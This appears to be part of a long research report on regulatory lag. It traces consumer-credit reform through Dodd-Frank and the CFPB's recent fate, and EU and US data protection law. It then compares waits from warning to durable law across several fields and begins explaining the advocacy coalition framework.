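Credit had become harder to understand. A typical credit card contract had grown from one page in the early 1980s to more than 30 pages by the early 2000s. Mortgage brokers could earn a fee for steering borrowers into needlessly expensive loans. Lenders sold subprime mortgages mainly to borrowers with weak credit, but Warren cited an estimate by the mortgage company Fannie Mae that half the people with ruinous subprime mortgages could have qualified for cheaper ones.

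Rules already existed, but they were scattered. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 set out what lenders had to disclose but did not cover many newer features of cards and mortgages. In 1994 Congress restricted the terms of the most expensive home loans, but the law covered few borrowers. States began passing stricter mortgage laws in 1999, but in 2004 a federal bank regulator declared that national banks did not have to obey them. The Supreme Court extended this exemption to the banks' mortgage subsidiaries in 2007. According to Warren, companies with no federal supervision made more than half of subprime mortgages in 2005.

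Elizabeth Warren proposed a commission, modeled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission founded in 1972, that would review financial products for safety and could require changes before lenders sold them. She was pessimistic about its political prospects because the financial industry was among the largest campaign donors and earlier bills against abusive mortgages had never got out of committee.

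Two years of foreclosures and bank rescues changed those prospects. By August 2009, according to *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009), both chambers had bills for such a commission and the Obama administration had proposed its own version. Title X of Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. The law left out Warren's idea of approving products in advance. It gave the bureau authority over lenders that had escaped federal supervision and transferred to it the rule-writing under many existing consumer laws.

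Three years is an exceptionally short wait, but that figure counts from Warren's article. Consumer groups had campaigned for limits on mortgage terms since at least the early 1990s, and counting from the 1994 law gives 16 years.

### Nearly 400 rules to write

Dodd-Frank left most of its detail to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted 398 required rulemakings and later revised the number to 390. Regulators had finished 40 per cent of them by the law's third anniversary (beSpacific, *Davis Polk*, 2013) and 52 per cent by the fourth (Dodd Frank Update, *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*, 2014).

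After five years, 247 of the 390 rules were final, or 63 per cent. Agencies had proposed another 60 but not the remaining 83, according to the mortgage trade publication theMReport. Of the 271 deadlines that had passed, they had met only 192 with final rules. A year later, Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) found that 274 rules were final but 80 still had no proposal, down from 83.

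A simple count of rules gives a minor reporting form the same weight as a major restriction on bank trading, so it cannot show how much of the reform was in force. Some difficult rules did stall. Regulators proposed limits on bankers' incentive pay in 2011 and again in 2016 but did not finish them. The delay also gave banks years to press for weaker versions after public anger about the crisis had faded.

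### Has Dodd-Frank held?

The strongest attempt in Congress to undo Dodd-Frank came in 2017, when the House passed a bill that would have removed much of the law, including most of the consumer bureau's powers. The Senate never voted on the bill. In May 2018 Congress passed a narrower law with support from both parties. It raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion and exempted most small banks from Dodd-Frank's limits on speculative trading.

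Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, which put it under the new threshold. A Federal Reserve review blamed the bank's managers but also found that looser rules after 2018 had made supervision less effective. Title VII counts as durable because the 2018 law left its main derivatives duties in place. Dealers still have to register, clear standardised swaps and report trades.

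The consumer bureau is a harder case. It survived two Supreme Court challenges. In 2020 the Court let the president dismiss the bureau's director at will but left the agency in place, and in 2024 it upheld the bureau's unusual funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress.

In February 2025 the new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop work and planned to cut about 90 per cent of them. The employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the layoffs. That July, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve. In March 2026 Vought offered the courts a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556. An appeals court sent that plan back to Jackson in June without approving it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). The two sides then agreed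 to wait until the Senate confirmed a new director. The layoffs remain blocked in the meantime, and the parties must report back in early January 2027 if nobody has been confirmed, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026).

Vought also tried to stop requesting money for the bureau. Government lawyers argued in November 2025 that the Federal Reserve could fund the bureau only out of profits, and that the Federal Reserve was making losses. Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) reports that a third district judge rejected this reading in September 2026 and held that the bureau's head must request the money it reasonably needs.

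Court orders have kept the bureau open, but it no longer enforces the law as it once did. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of firms and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Almost 40 per cent of the staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, even though layoffs were blocked.

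The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its authority. According to its half-yearly report, summarised in National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026), it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims. The bureau also ended 16 orders against companies early. Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown* (2026) estimates that the cases the bureau abandoned could have returned more than $3 billion to consumers. Consumer Reports campaigns for a strong bureau, and the estimate assumes that the bureau would have won.

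Lenders' core legal duties remain law, and states can enforce many of them. The statute has so far met the test of durability, but much of its enforcement has been lost. The date when it became durable law is provisional until the dispute over staffing ends.

### The four dates

For securities and deposits, the durable-law date is 1933 because securities registration and deposit insurance both date from that year, although the SEC followed in 1934. Kansas adopted the first rule a year before the Pujo inquiry, which sets the advocacy date. Counting deposit insurance alone would give a much longer period, 47 years from the first bill in Congress.

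For derivatives dealers, the warning date is 1994, when GAO published a report that contained both the warning and the first clear demand for rules. Counting from Born's proposal instead would shorten the wait for those rules to 12 years. Earlier rules on fraud and bank capital affected parts of the market, but none covered the dealers as a group. For consumer credit, the warning date is 2000, when the Treasury and the federal housing department published a joint report on abusive mortgages.

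| Date | Securities and deposits | Over-the-counter derivatives | Consumer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1907: panic in New York | 1994: GAO warns about linked dealers | 2000: federal report on abusive mortgages |
| Advocacy date | 1912: Pujo inquiry begins | 1994: GAO asks Congress to regulate dealers | 2007: Warren proposes an agency |
| First-rule date | 1911: Kansas requires permits to sell securities | 2010: Dodd-Frank, Title VII | 1994: Congress restricts high-cost home loans |
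| Durable-law date | 1933: Securities Act and Banking Act | 2010: Dodd-Frank, Title VII | 2010: Dodd-Frank, Title X (provisional) |
| Years from advocacy date to durable law | 21 | 16 | 3 |
| Years from warning date to durable law | 26 | 16 | 10 |

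## How long did data protection take?

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, three years after a widely read American book warned about computer databanks. The European Union (EU) took until 1995 to adopt rules for all its members. The United States, where much of the early thinking took place, still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in late 2026.

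### The alarm over databanks

In 1965 a committee of American economists who wanted better data for research proposed a National Data Center, which would combine the statistical records of many federal agencies on computers. At House hearings in July 1966, critics warned that the same computers could assemble a file on every citizen. Congress never funded the centre.

Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, published *Privacy and Freedom* the following year. He defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this view, a databank could harm people even if every entry was accurate and none was secret, because it combined facts they had given to different offices for different reasons.

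The warning date is 1967, when Westin's book gave lawyers and officials a common account of the problem. Doll and Hill could count patients, but Westin mostly had to predict how governments and companies would use computers they were only starting to buy.

### Early laws, mostly for governments

Hesse passed its law while it was linking its public offices through a central computing service. The law let people demand the correction of false records, and an independent commissioner investigated complaints and reported to the state parliament. This report does not date the first rule from Hesse's law, because the law covered only public bodies.

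Sweden's Data Act of 1973 bound firms. After a public dispute over the 1970 census, the Swedish parliament required anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on people to get a permit from a new Data Inspection Board. Keeping a file without a permit could lead to a fine or up to a year in prison.

In the United States, Congress started with a single industry. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of October 1970 let people find out what credit bureaus held on them and dispute errors. A federal advisory committee then proposed general rules in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973). It called them "fair information practices", and most later privacy laws build on them:

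- No organisation should keep files on people whose very existence is secret.
- People should be able to find out what a file says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- An organisation that collected data for one purpose should not use it for another without consent.
- People should be able to correct their records.
- Organisations should make sure their data is reliable and guard against its misuse.

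The committee wanted Congress to impose these duties on companies as well as government, with criminal penalties and a right for individuals to sue. Senator Sam Ervin's privacy bill of 1974 originally covered private organisations too, but the Privacy Act, which President Ford signed that December after Watergate, bound only federal agencies. Congress also dropped plans for a permanent privacy regulator and set up a temporary study commission, which in 1977 recommended separate rules for separate industries. Congress has largely kept to that approach, passing laws on video rental records in 1988, children's online data in 1998 and bank customers' data in 1999.

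### Regulators who wanted European rules

In February 1975 the European Parliament called for a directive on data protection, an EU law that would oblige each member state to pass matching national laws. The Parliament had little power at the time. Only the European Commission could propose legislation, and it was more interested in building up a European computer industry. In 1981 the Commission merely recommended that governments join a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation.

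That treaty, Convention 108, followed guidelines that the OECD issued in 1980. Both aimed to protect people while keeping data moving between countries, but neither gave Europe a uniform law. The guidelines were voluntary, and the convention bound only the governments that ratified it. In 1990, five of the twelve member states, including Italy and Spain, still had no general data protection law.

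These gaps gave national regulators a reason to intervene in trade. In the 1970s Sweden's board refused to let a county send residents' details to a British firm that was to make plastic health cards, because Britain had no data protection law. In 1989 the French regulator stopped Fiat's French subsidiary from sending staff records to its parent company in Turin until the parent promised by contract to protect them to French standards. The regulators also met each year, and in 1989 they jointly called for Community-wide rules.

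The political scientist Abraham Newman argued in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008) that these officials were the main reason for the directive. They had technical knowledge that the Commission lacked, and their power to block transfers threatened its plans for a single European market. The British government and much of industry opposed the directive, which is Newman's objection to the simpler explanation that firms trading across borders needed one set of rules. His account also explains the timing better, since national laws had differed since the 1970s but the Commission proposed nothing until 1990, after regulators had begun to use their powers.

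In Europe, early national data protection laws created agencies with a stake in stronger international laws. The other four fields had no comparable regulators.

The directive took five more years to negotiate. Governments and Parliament adopted it in October 1995, with Britain abstaining. Member states gave up the right to block transfers to one another on privacy grounds, and in return every state had to guarantee a common level of protection. They had three years to pass national laws, but France did not finish until 2004.

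### From the directive to the GDPR

In 2012 national laws under the directive still differed, and some regulators could impose only small fines. That January the Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply directly to firms without waiting for national laws. Companies lobbied hard against it, and members of the European Parliament submitted nearly 4,000 amendments.

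In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. That October the parliamentary committee responsible for the regulation approved a strong version of it with only one vote against. The committee also restored a limit on handing data to foreign authorities, which the Commission had removed from an early draft after American lobbying. The full Parliament backed the text in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10.

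Agustín Rossi's *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) attributes the outcome mainly to the disclosures. They made it harder for American companies to argue for weaker rules, but a proposal was already under negotiation when Snowden spoke, and national governments took two more years to agree their own position. The disclosures probably affected the strength of the law more than its arrival, much as the General Motors scandal did for car safety. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018.

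| Instrument | Whom it bound | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| OECD guidelines, 1980 | Nobody | Eight shared principles, including limits on collection and use |
| Convention 108, 1981 | Governments that ratified it | A duty to write the principles into national law, with extra protection for sensitive data such as health records |
| Directive, 1995 | Member states, and firms through national laws | A list of lawful grounds for using data, an independent regulator in every state, limits on exports from the EU |
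| GDPR, 2016 | Firms and public bodies directly | Large fines, rapid reporting of data breaches, a right to move data to another service |

The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €2 billion.

### Does the European regime still hold?

Regulators had imposed about €5.9 billion in GDPR fines by January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed €3.5 billion of that. These totals are for fines announced rather than collected, and companies often appeal.

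Enforcement can also be slow. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, was fined €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Clubic's *EDRi*, an interview with a digital rights campaigner, traces the fine to a ten-year legal battle between the privacy group noyb and the Irish regulator. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, first complained about the transfers in 2013, shortly after Snowden's disclosures.

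The most serious attempt to loosen the regulation has been the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission itself proposed on 19 November 2025. The Commission estimated that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that the Commission proposed it without an impact assessment, and that more than 100 civil society organisations called it a covert attempt to dismantle protections.

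The same article reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to four past disputes. In one, Uber drivers used their right of access to learn how the company's systems matched them with passengers and set their pay. An Amsterdam appeals court ruled largely for them in 2023. Under the proposal, a company could resist such a request by arguing that the driver wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The institute speaks for trade unions, but the problem it describes is real, because workers often can't prove misuse of data that only their employer holds.

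On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position. Firms must currently tell their regulator about a data breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Council would require a report only if the risk is high, and would allow 96 hours, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains.

A larger dispute is over which data the law covers. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council kept the current definition of personal data. But noyb says the text would put many user IDs and other pseudonyms outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Noyb also objects that companies could generally use personal data for AI without consent, although people would keep a right to object.

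The two accounts are compatible because the Council left the wording of the definition alone but added an article on pseudonymous data. Under this article, as Lewis Silkin describes it, the same record could be personal data for a company that can identify the person but not for an outside recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The EU's highest court had already ruled along these lines, so part of the change would only write existing case law into the regulation. How much online tracking would escape the law depends on how easily companies could claim they cannot identify anyone.

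noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy proposed by members of the European Parliament. Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November 2026 and must adopt a position before negotiations with the Council can start. None of the proposed changes to the GDPR is law yet, and they would leave its regulators, fines and main individual rights in place, so the regime still meets the test of durability.

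### Fifty years of American bills

The United States has no general data protection law, but the Federal Trade Commission can punish firms that deceive customers about privacy. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion, more than any European regulator had by then imposed under the GDPR. It could do so because Facebook had broken an earlier settlement with the agency. A company that collects data widely and says so in its privacy policy is much harder to punish.

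The commission voted three to two in 2000 to ask Congress for an online privacy law, but withdrew its support the next year under a new chairman. A Senate committee approved a bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. President Obama proposed a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" in 2012 and published a draft bill in 2015, which industry considered too strict and privacy groups too weak.

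Pressure for regulation grew in 2018, when the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive but passed nothing. That June, California enacted a general privacy law within about a week to keep a stricter version off the November ballot. In *Big Tech Is Jeopardizing Your Data Privacy*, Blackburn (2026) recalls that she and Roger Wicker, a fellow Republican senator, introduced a comprehensive federal bill in 2020 and again in 2021.

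The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer when a House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. But the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, was from California and would not bring it to a vote in a form that weakened her state's law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee agreed on a new version, the American Privacy Rights Act. House Republican leaders objected, and the committee cancelled its vote that June.

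These bills kept failing over the same two questions. The first is preemption, or whether federal law should replace state laws. Companies want a single national standard, while states with strong laws want Congress to set a minimum that they can exceed. The second is whether individuals can sue or only public authorities can.

ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) argues against both compromises. The think tank says the 2022 and 2024 bills left so many state laws standing that they defeated the purpose of preemption, and that even limited private lawsuits would invite baseless claims. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data lets people sue, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case over face recognition. Supporters say this proves that private suits can enforce a law when officials do not. Opponents point out that the Illinois law lets people claim damages without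 showing any loss.

House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it on 22 April, and it would give firms 45 days to correct a violation (Bateman, *US SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. It would displace every state law that "relate[s] to the provisions of this Act" (Consumer Finance Monitor, *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act*, 2026). Individuals could not sue under it.

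At a House hearing on a data privacy bill on 3 June, the subcommittee's Republican chair said that the laws of 22 states confused businesses and left Americans in other states unprotected. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and would stop Californians from deleting their records from all data brokers in one step. A witness from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, added that companies could go on collecting whatever they liked if they disclosed it, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

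Each new state law makes agreement on a federal law harder, because its supporters have something to lose from preemption. Mondaq's *The Privacy Patchwork Grows* reports that Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont have recently joined the states with privacy laws. In Europe, differences between national laws made agreement easier. Regulators could stop data from leaving for a country with weak rules, so companies and governments had a reason to want common ones. American state privacy laws do not restrict transfers to other states in this way.

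Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the result had upended Republican plans to override state privacy laws. The SECURE Data Act will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, describes federal privacy legislation as only a possible priority for the next Congress. On 3 December, Democratic Congresswoman April McClain Delaney introduced a bill about the administration's own handling of personal data, the subject of the 1974 Act (*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026).

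### The four dates

The starting date for advocacy in Europe is when the European Parliament first called for a directive. Members of the Council of Europe's assembly had asked in 1968 whether existing laws protected privacy against new technology, but they wanted a study rather than rules. The date for the first rule is that of Sweden's law. It would be 1970 if Hesse's law for public bodies counted.

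The durable-law date is 1995, the year of the directive, because the GDPR kept the directive's core duties when it replaced it. Counting to the GDPR's adoption would make the wait from the advocacy date about twice as long, at 41 years. For the United States, the advocacy date is 1973, when the federal advisory committee asked for rules on companies as well as government. California passed a state law in 2018, 45 years later.

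| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1967: Westin publishes *Privacy and Freedom* | 1967: Westin publishes *Privacy and Freedom* |
| Advocacy date | 1975: European Parliament calls for a directive | 1973: federal committee proposes a general law |
| First-rule date | 1973: Sweden requires permits for computer files on people | 1970: Congress regulates credit bureaus |
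| Durable-law date | 1995: Data Protection Directive | No comprehensive federal law by late 2026 |
| Years from advocacy date to durable law | 20 | At least 53 |
| Years from warning date to durable law | 28 | At least 59 |

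## How do the five durations compare, and how far can they be generalised?

In the five fields, the median wait between organised advocacy and a durable law was 20 years, and the mean was 22. Car safety had the shortest wait, at 10 years, and tobacco the longest, at 48. The table gives the dates for all eight regimes, but the averages count each field once. The finance figure is for securities and deposits, because those laws have been tested longest, and the data protection figure is for the European Union.

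| Regime | Warning date | Advocacy date | First-rule date | Durable-law date | Years, advocacy to first rule | Years, advocacy to durable law | Years, warning to durable law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, US | 1950 | 1961 | 1965 | 2009 | 4 | 48 | 59 |
| Car safety, US | 1942 | 1956 | 1961 | 1966 | 5 | 10 | 24 |
| Acid rain, US | 1967 | 1979 | 1984 | 1990 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Securities and deposits, US | 1907 | 1912 | 1911 | 1933 | −1 | 21 | 26 |
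| Data protection, EU | 1967 | 1975 | 1973 | 1995 | −2 | 20 | 28 |
| Over-the-counter derivatives, US | 1994 | 1994 | 2010 | 2010 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Consumer credit, US | 2000 | 2007 | 1994 | 2010 (provisional) | −13 | 3 | 10 |
| Data protection, US | 1967 | 1973 | 1970 | None by late 2026 | −3 | At least 53 | At least 59 |

A negative number means that a government made the first rule before the advocacy date.

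Tobacco raises the mean considerably. The other four fields have a mean and median of 15.5 years. Adding derivatives and consumer credit to the original five lowers the median to 16 years and the mean to about 18.

### Changing the start or the end of the count

Car safety is the fastest of the five fields by one count and the slowest by another.

| Interval | Median | Mean | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
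| Advocacy to durable law | 20 | 22 | Car safety, 10 | Tobacco, 48 |
| Warning to durable law | 26 | 32 | Acid rain, 23 | Tobacco, 59 |
| Advocacy to first rule | 4 | 2.2 | EU data protection, −2 | Car safety and acid rain, 5 |
| Warning to first rule | 15 | 12.2 | Securities and deposits, 4 | Car safety, 19 |

Car safety no longer ranks first if the count starts at the warning, because DeHaven published his research 14 years before Congress held hearings on traffic safety. Ending the count at the first rule changes the order more, moving tobacco from last place to the middle.

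Four of the five waits from warning to durable law fall between 23 and 28 years. This similarity probably comes from the choice of dates, so it is weak evidence that governments need about a quarter of a century to deal with a new hazard. Dating the warning about car crashes to 1953 instead of 1942 cuts that wait from 24 years to 13. Derivatives took 16 years and consumer credit took 10.

The median wait from advocacy to durable law is just as sensitive to defensible changes in what is counted. Ending the tobacco count at the 1970 ban on broadcast advertising gives a wait of 9 years and lowers the median for the five fields to 11. If instead the finance count covers only deposit insurance, starting with the first bill in Congress, and the European data protection count runs to the GDPR, those waits become 47 and 41 years and the median rises to 41.

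Counting only the years to the first rule also hides how much work remained. A durable law took another 5, 6, 22, 22 and 44 years in the five fields. Similarly, Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, lists the series among regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harm. Stopping the count at the first steamboat Act would leave out the 33 years between it and the third.

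### Campaigns that have not yet won

Choosing only fields in which advocates won creates selection bias, because the slowest campaigns are the least likely to have finished. Statisticians call an unfinished case "censored" because they know only its minimum duration. American privacy law is one such case, at 53 years so far.

Adding it to the five fields gives waits of 10, 11, 20, 21, 48 and at least 53 years. The median is 20.5 years and will stay there no matter when Congress acts. The mean is at least 27.2 years and will be higher the longer Congress takes. It would be 29.5 if Congress passed a law in 2040.

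The mean is 22 years without the American case, but that leaves out the slowest campaign. Counting its 53 years as the full wait raises the mean to 27.2 years, but this treats the campaign as if it had ended in 2026.

The median is reliable only while unfinished campaigns are a small part of the sample. If five campaigns start on the same day and win after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, their median wait is 20 years and their mean is 31. A historian who studies only the winners after 25 years will find three campaigns, with a median wait of 10 years and a mean of just under 12. If one of the five never wins, the group has no meaningful mean wait, but it still has a median.

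*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington, whether or not a law resulted. On most of the issues, policy did not change over several years. Many lobbyists want to keep the existing policy, so this is not a failure rate for campaigns against hazards. But it does suggest that a set of five successful campaigns leaves out much of what advocates attempt.

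### Harms that governments dealt with quickly

A second bias works in the opposite direction. Long fights leave better records, so they are easier to find and more tempting to write about. If a government restricts a chemical soon after the first warning and manufacturers switch to another, historians have no decades of hearings, leaked memoranda and lawsuits to study.

The best-known collection of regulatory histories, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), has this problem. In it, experts on 14 hazards dated the early warnings and analysed how governments and others had used them. According to the concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, many years passed in many of the cases between the discovery of the hazard and effective action.

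Asbestos is the most striking example. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, wrote in 1898 that breathing asbestos dust was injurious, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, according to the introduction to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. That century covers several harms identified at different times. The agency's 2013 conclusions, published under the same title, date the identification of asbestosis, a lung disease, to between 1906 and 1929, lung cancer from asbestos to 1955 and the cancer mesothelioma to 1960. Counting from 1960 gives 38 years. A complete ban is also a much stricter end point than a first binding rule.

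Other cases in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) also vary widely in how long action took. Many experts warned about leaded petrol in the United States in 1925, but governments began to phase it out only in the 1970s. In Japan, officials identified Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, in 1956 and traced it to a factory's waste. The company stopped using the process responsible 12 years later, though the government had not forced it to.

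An editor, an editorial team and advisers chose the topics for the second volume. Most cases in both volumes are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. A collection of neglected warnings will naturally show long delays, but it cannot show how often warnings are neglected.

The agency also looked for the opposite mistake, in which governments regulate a risk that does not exist or is trivial. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 of these "false positives" alleged by critics and confirmed four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the regulation of saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the others involved real risks, unsettled science, alarms that never led to regulation, or a trade-off between two risks.

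That is useful evidence against the idea that governments often regulate imaginary dangers, but it does not correct the bias in the durations, because the missing cases are real dangers that governments regulated promptly. Maynard came closer to this problem in *Late lessons from early warnings*, his review of the 2001 volume for an occupational medicine journal. He thought the volume was clearly written in the belief that regulators often get things wrong, and objected that there is no way of knowing how often they get things right. He also doubted that anyone could reliably identify false positives. For example, a company may abandon a drug after a worrying laboratory result, and nobody will ever learn whether it would have hurt patients.

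Leaving out unfinished campaigns makes the average wait look too short, while leaving out quick successes has the opposite effect. Nobody has a complete list of either kind of case, so the two errors would cancel out only by chance.

### Evidence from other samples

A more representative study would start with a list of hazards or technologies and time the response to each, including the cases in which nothing happened. Little work of this kind exists. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* found that almost all the research on regulatory lags dealt with heavily regulated industries such as insurance and utilities. One study it cites measured how regulation slows companies, rather than how long a technology goes unregulated. It found that the period of price changes in car insurance lasted 11 months in American states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it.

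He therefore made his own estimates for three technologies: more than 5 years for high-frequency trading, more than 6 for self-driving cars and about 30 for hacking. The first two are minimums. When he wrote in 2013, Congress had passed no law on high-frequency trading and he saw little prospect of one, so the wait could have been much longer than 5 years. The estimates also run only until a first serious response, which need not be a durable law. They are informal guesses about three examples he chose himself, but they do suggest that long lags occur outside the five fields.

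GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) provides much stronger evidence, but on a narrower subject. GAO timed all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issued between 1981 and 2010. These included obscure rules, such as one on servicing wheels, as well as famous ones on asbestos and benzene. GAO measured the time from OSHA's first public notice that it was working on a standard to publication of the final rule.

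OSHA standards took an average of 93 months, or 7 years and 9 months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years for a standard on construction scaffolds. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the following decade.

All 58 standards came from the same agency under the same 1970 statute, yet the slowest took about 15 times as long as the fastest. A range of 10 to 48 years is therefore unsurprising for laws on five different subjects, passed by legislatures in different decades. The average of such a varied group is of little use for predicting how long the next case will take.

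Congress or a court set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 months for the rest. The deadlines may have sped up the work, but Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, such as public comment. Congress and judges may also have set deadlines mainly for hazards that already had strong evidence.

Both quick and slow standards were overturned. A court later threw out the 15-month standard, a broad update of limits on workers' exposure to chemicals. Congress cancelled OSHA's ergonomics standard, which covered injuries from repetitive or awkward work and had taken more than eight years to write.

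GAO's average also leaves out unfinished standards. OSHA had been developing a standard on silica dust since 1997, one on beryllium since 2000 and one on floors and other walking surfaces since 2003. Including the years already spent on these three would raise the average by only two or three months, because the sample has 58 finished standards, whereas adding one unfinished case to the five fields raised their mean by at least five years.

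OSHA is unusually slow for an American agency. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA's rulemaking takes about 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. Courts require OSHA to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry it affects. Its staff usually gather the evidence by visiting workplaces, but employers can refuse to let them in. Staff can survey an industry instead, but preparing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year.

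The GAO figures count only the time after an agency has legal authority, so they are not an independent estimate of how long a regime takes to build.

### What five cases can support

Even a random sample of five would leave a wide margin of error. Each case would have an even chance of taking longer than the true median for all successful campaigns, so the chance that all five took longer would be 1 in 32, as would the chance that all five took less time. The true median would therefore lie between the shortest and longest waits in 15 out of 16 such samples. For these five fields, that range is 10 to 48 years.

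The actual margin is wider because the five fields are not a random sample. They are also not fully independent. John Dingell had power over both car safety and acid rain bills, and Henry Waxman worked on both acid rain and tobacco, so one politician gaining or losing a committee post could affect the wait in two fields.

Five cases are still enough to disprove some general claims. Car safety shows that a durable law can pass without decades of advocacy. Tobacco shows that a government can leave a product largely unregulated for decades after experts have shown that it kills. It also shows that a first rule is weak evidence that the full set of regulations is nearly complete.

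The five cases give some support to the idea that first rules come early. In every field, a government had made one within five years of the advocacy date, although the first rule on derivatives took 16 years.

Five cases are too few to explain why some fields took longer. The European Environment Agency lists several causes of delay, including short political horizons, unfamiliar technologies, cautious scientific standards, powerful vested interests and institutions that favour the status quo. Most of the five fields had several of these at once. A historian can trace how an obstacle delayed a particular bill but cannot estimate how many years that obstacle usually adds, because there are more possible causes than cases.

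The averages are also a poor guide to other political systems, because four of the five durable laws are American. West Germany, for example, set binding limits on the pollution behind acid rain seven years before Congress did.

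## What does the advocacy coalition framework mean by "a decade or more"?

The advocacy coalition framework (ACF) is a theory of policy change in which groups with shared beliefs compete over a policy for years. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s, and researchers who use it study change over "a decade or more". That phrase is mainly advice on how long to study a policy, rather than a forecast that laws take about ten years. The framework is better at explaining how a policy changed than at predicting when it will change.

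### Coalitions and their beliefs

Modern policy is so complex that people have to specialise to have any influence. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, use the term "policy subsystem" for the people and organisations that regularly try to influence one policy area in one territory, such as water policy in California. A subsystem includes legislators, officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers, specialist journalists and some judges.

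Within a subsystem, people look for allies who share their beliefs about the policy. Allies who also coordinate their actions form an advocacy coalition. They may draw up a joint plan or just watch what the others do and respond to it. Most subsystems have two to five coalitions, and one usually dominates because more of its members hold positions of legal authority. In American tobacco policy, for example, the industry's coalition included powerful committee chairs.

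The beliefs that divide coalitions come at three levels:

| Level of belief | What it covers | Example from tobacco | How hard it is to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Basic values that apply to most policies | How far government should interfere in markets | Very hard, because people form these beliefs largely in childhood |
| Policy core | Basic positions on the whole subsystem, including what causes its problems | Whether a federal agency should regulate cigarettes | Hard, even with strong new evidence |
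| Secondary | Details of particular rules, budgets or places | How large a pack warning should be | Easier, because fewer people have to agree and they need less evidence |

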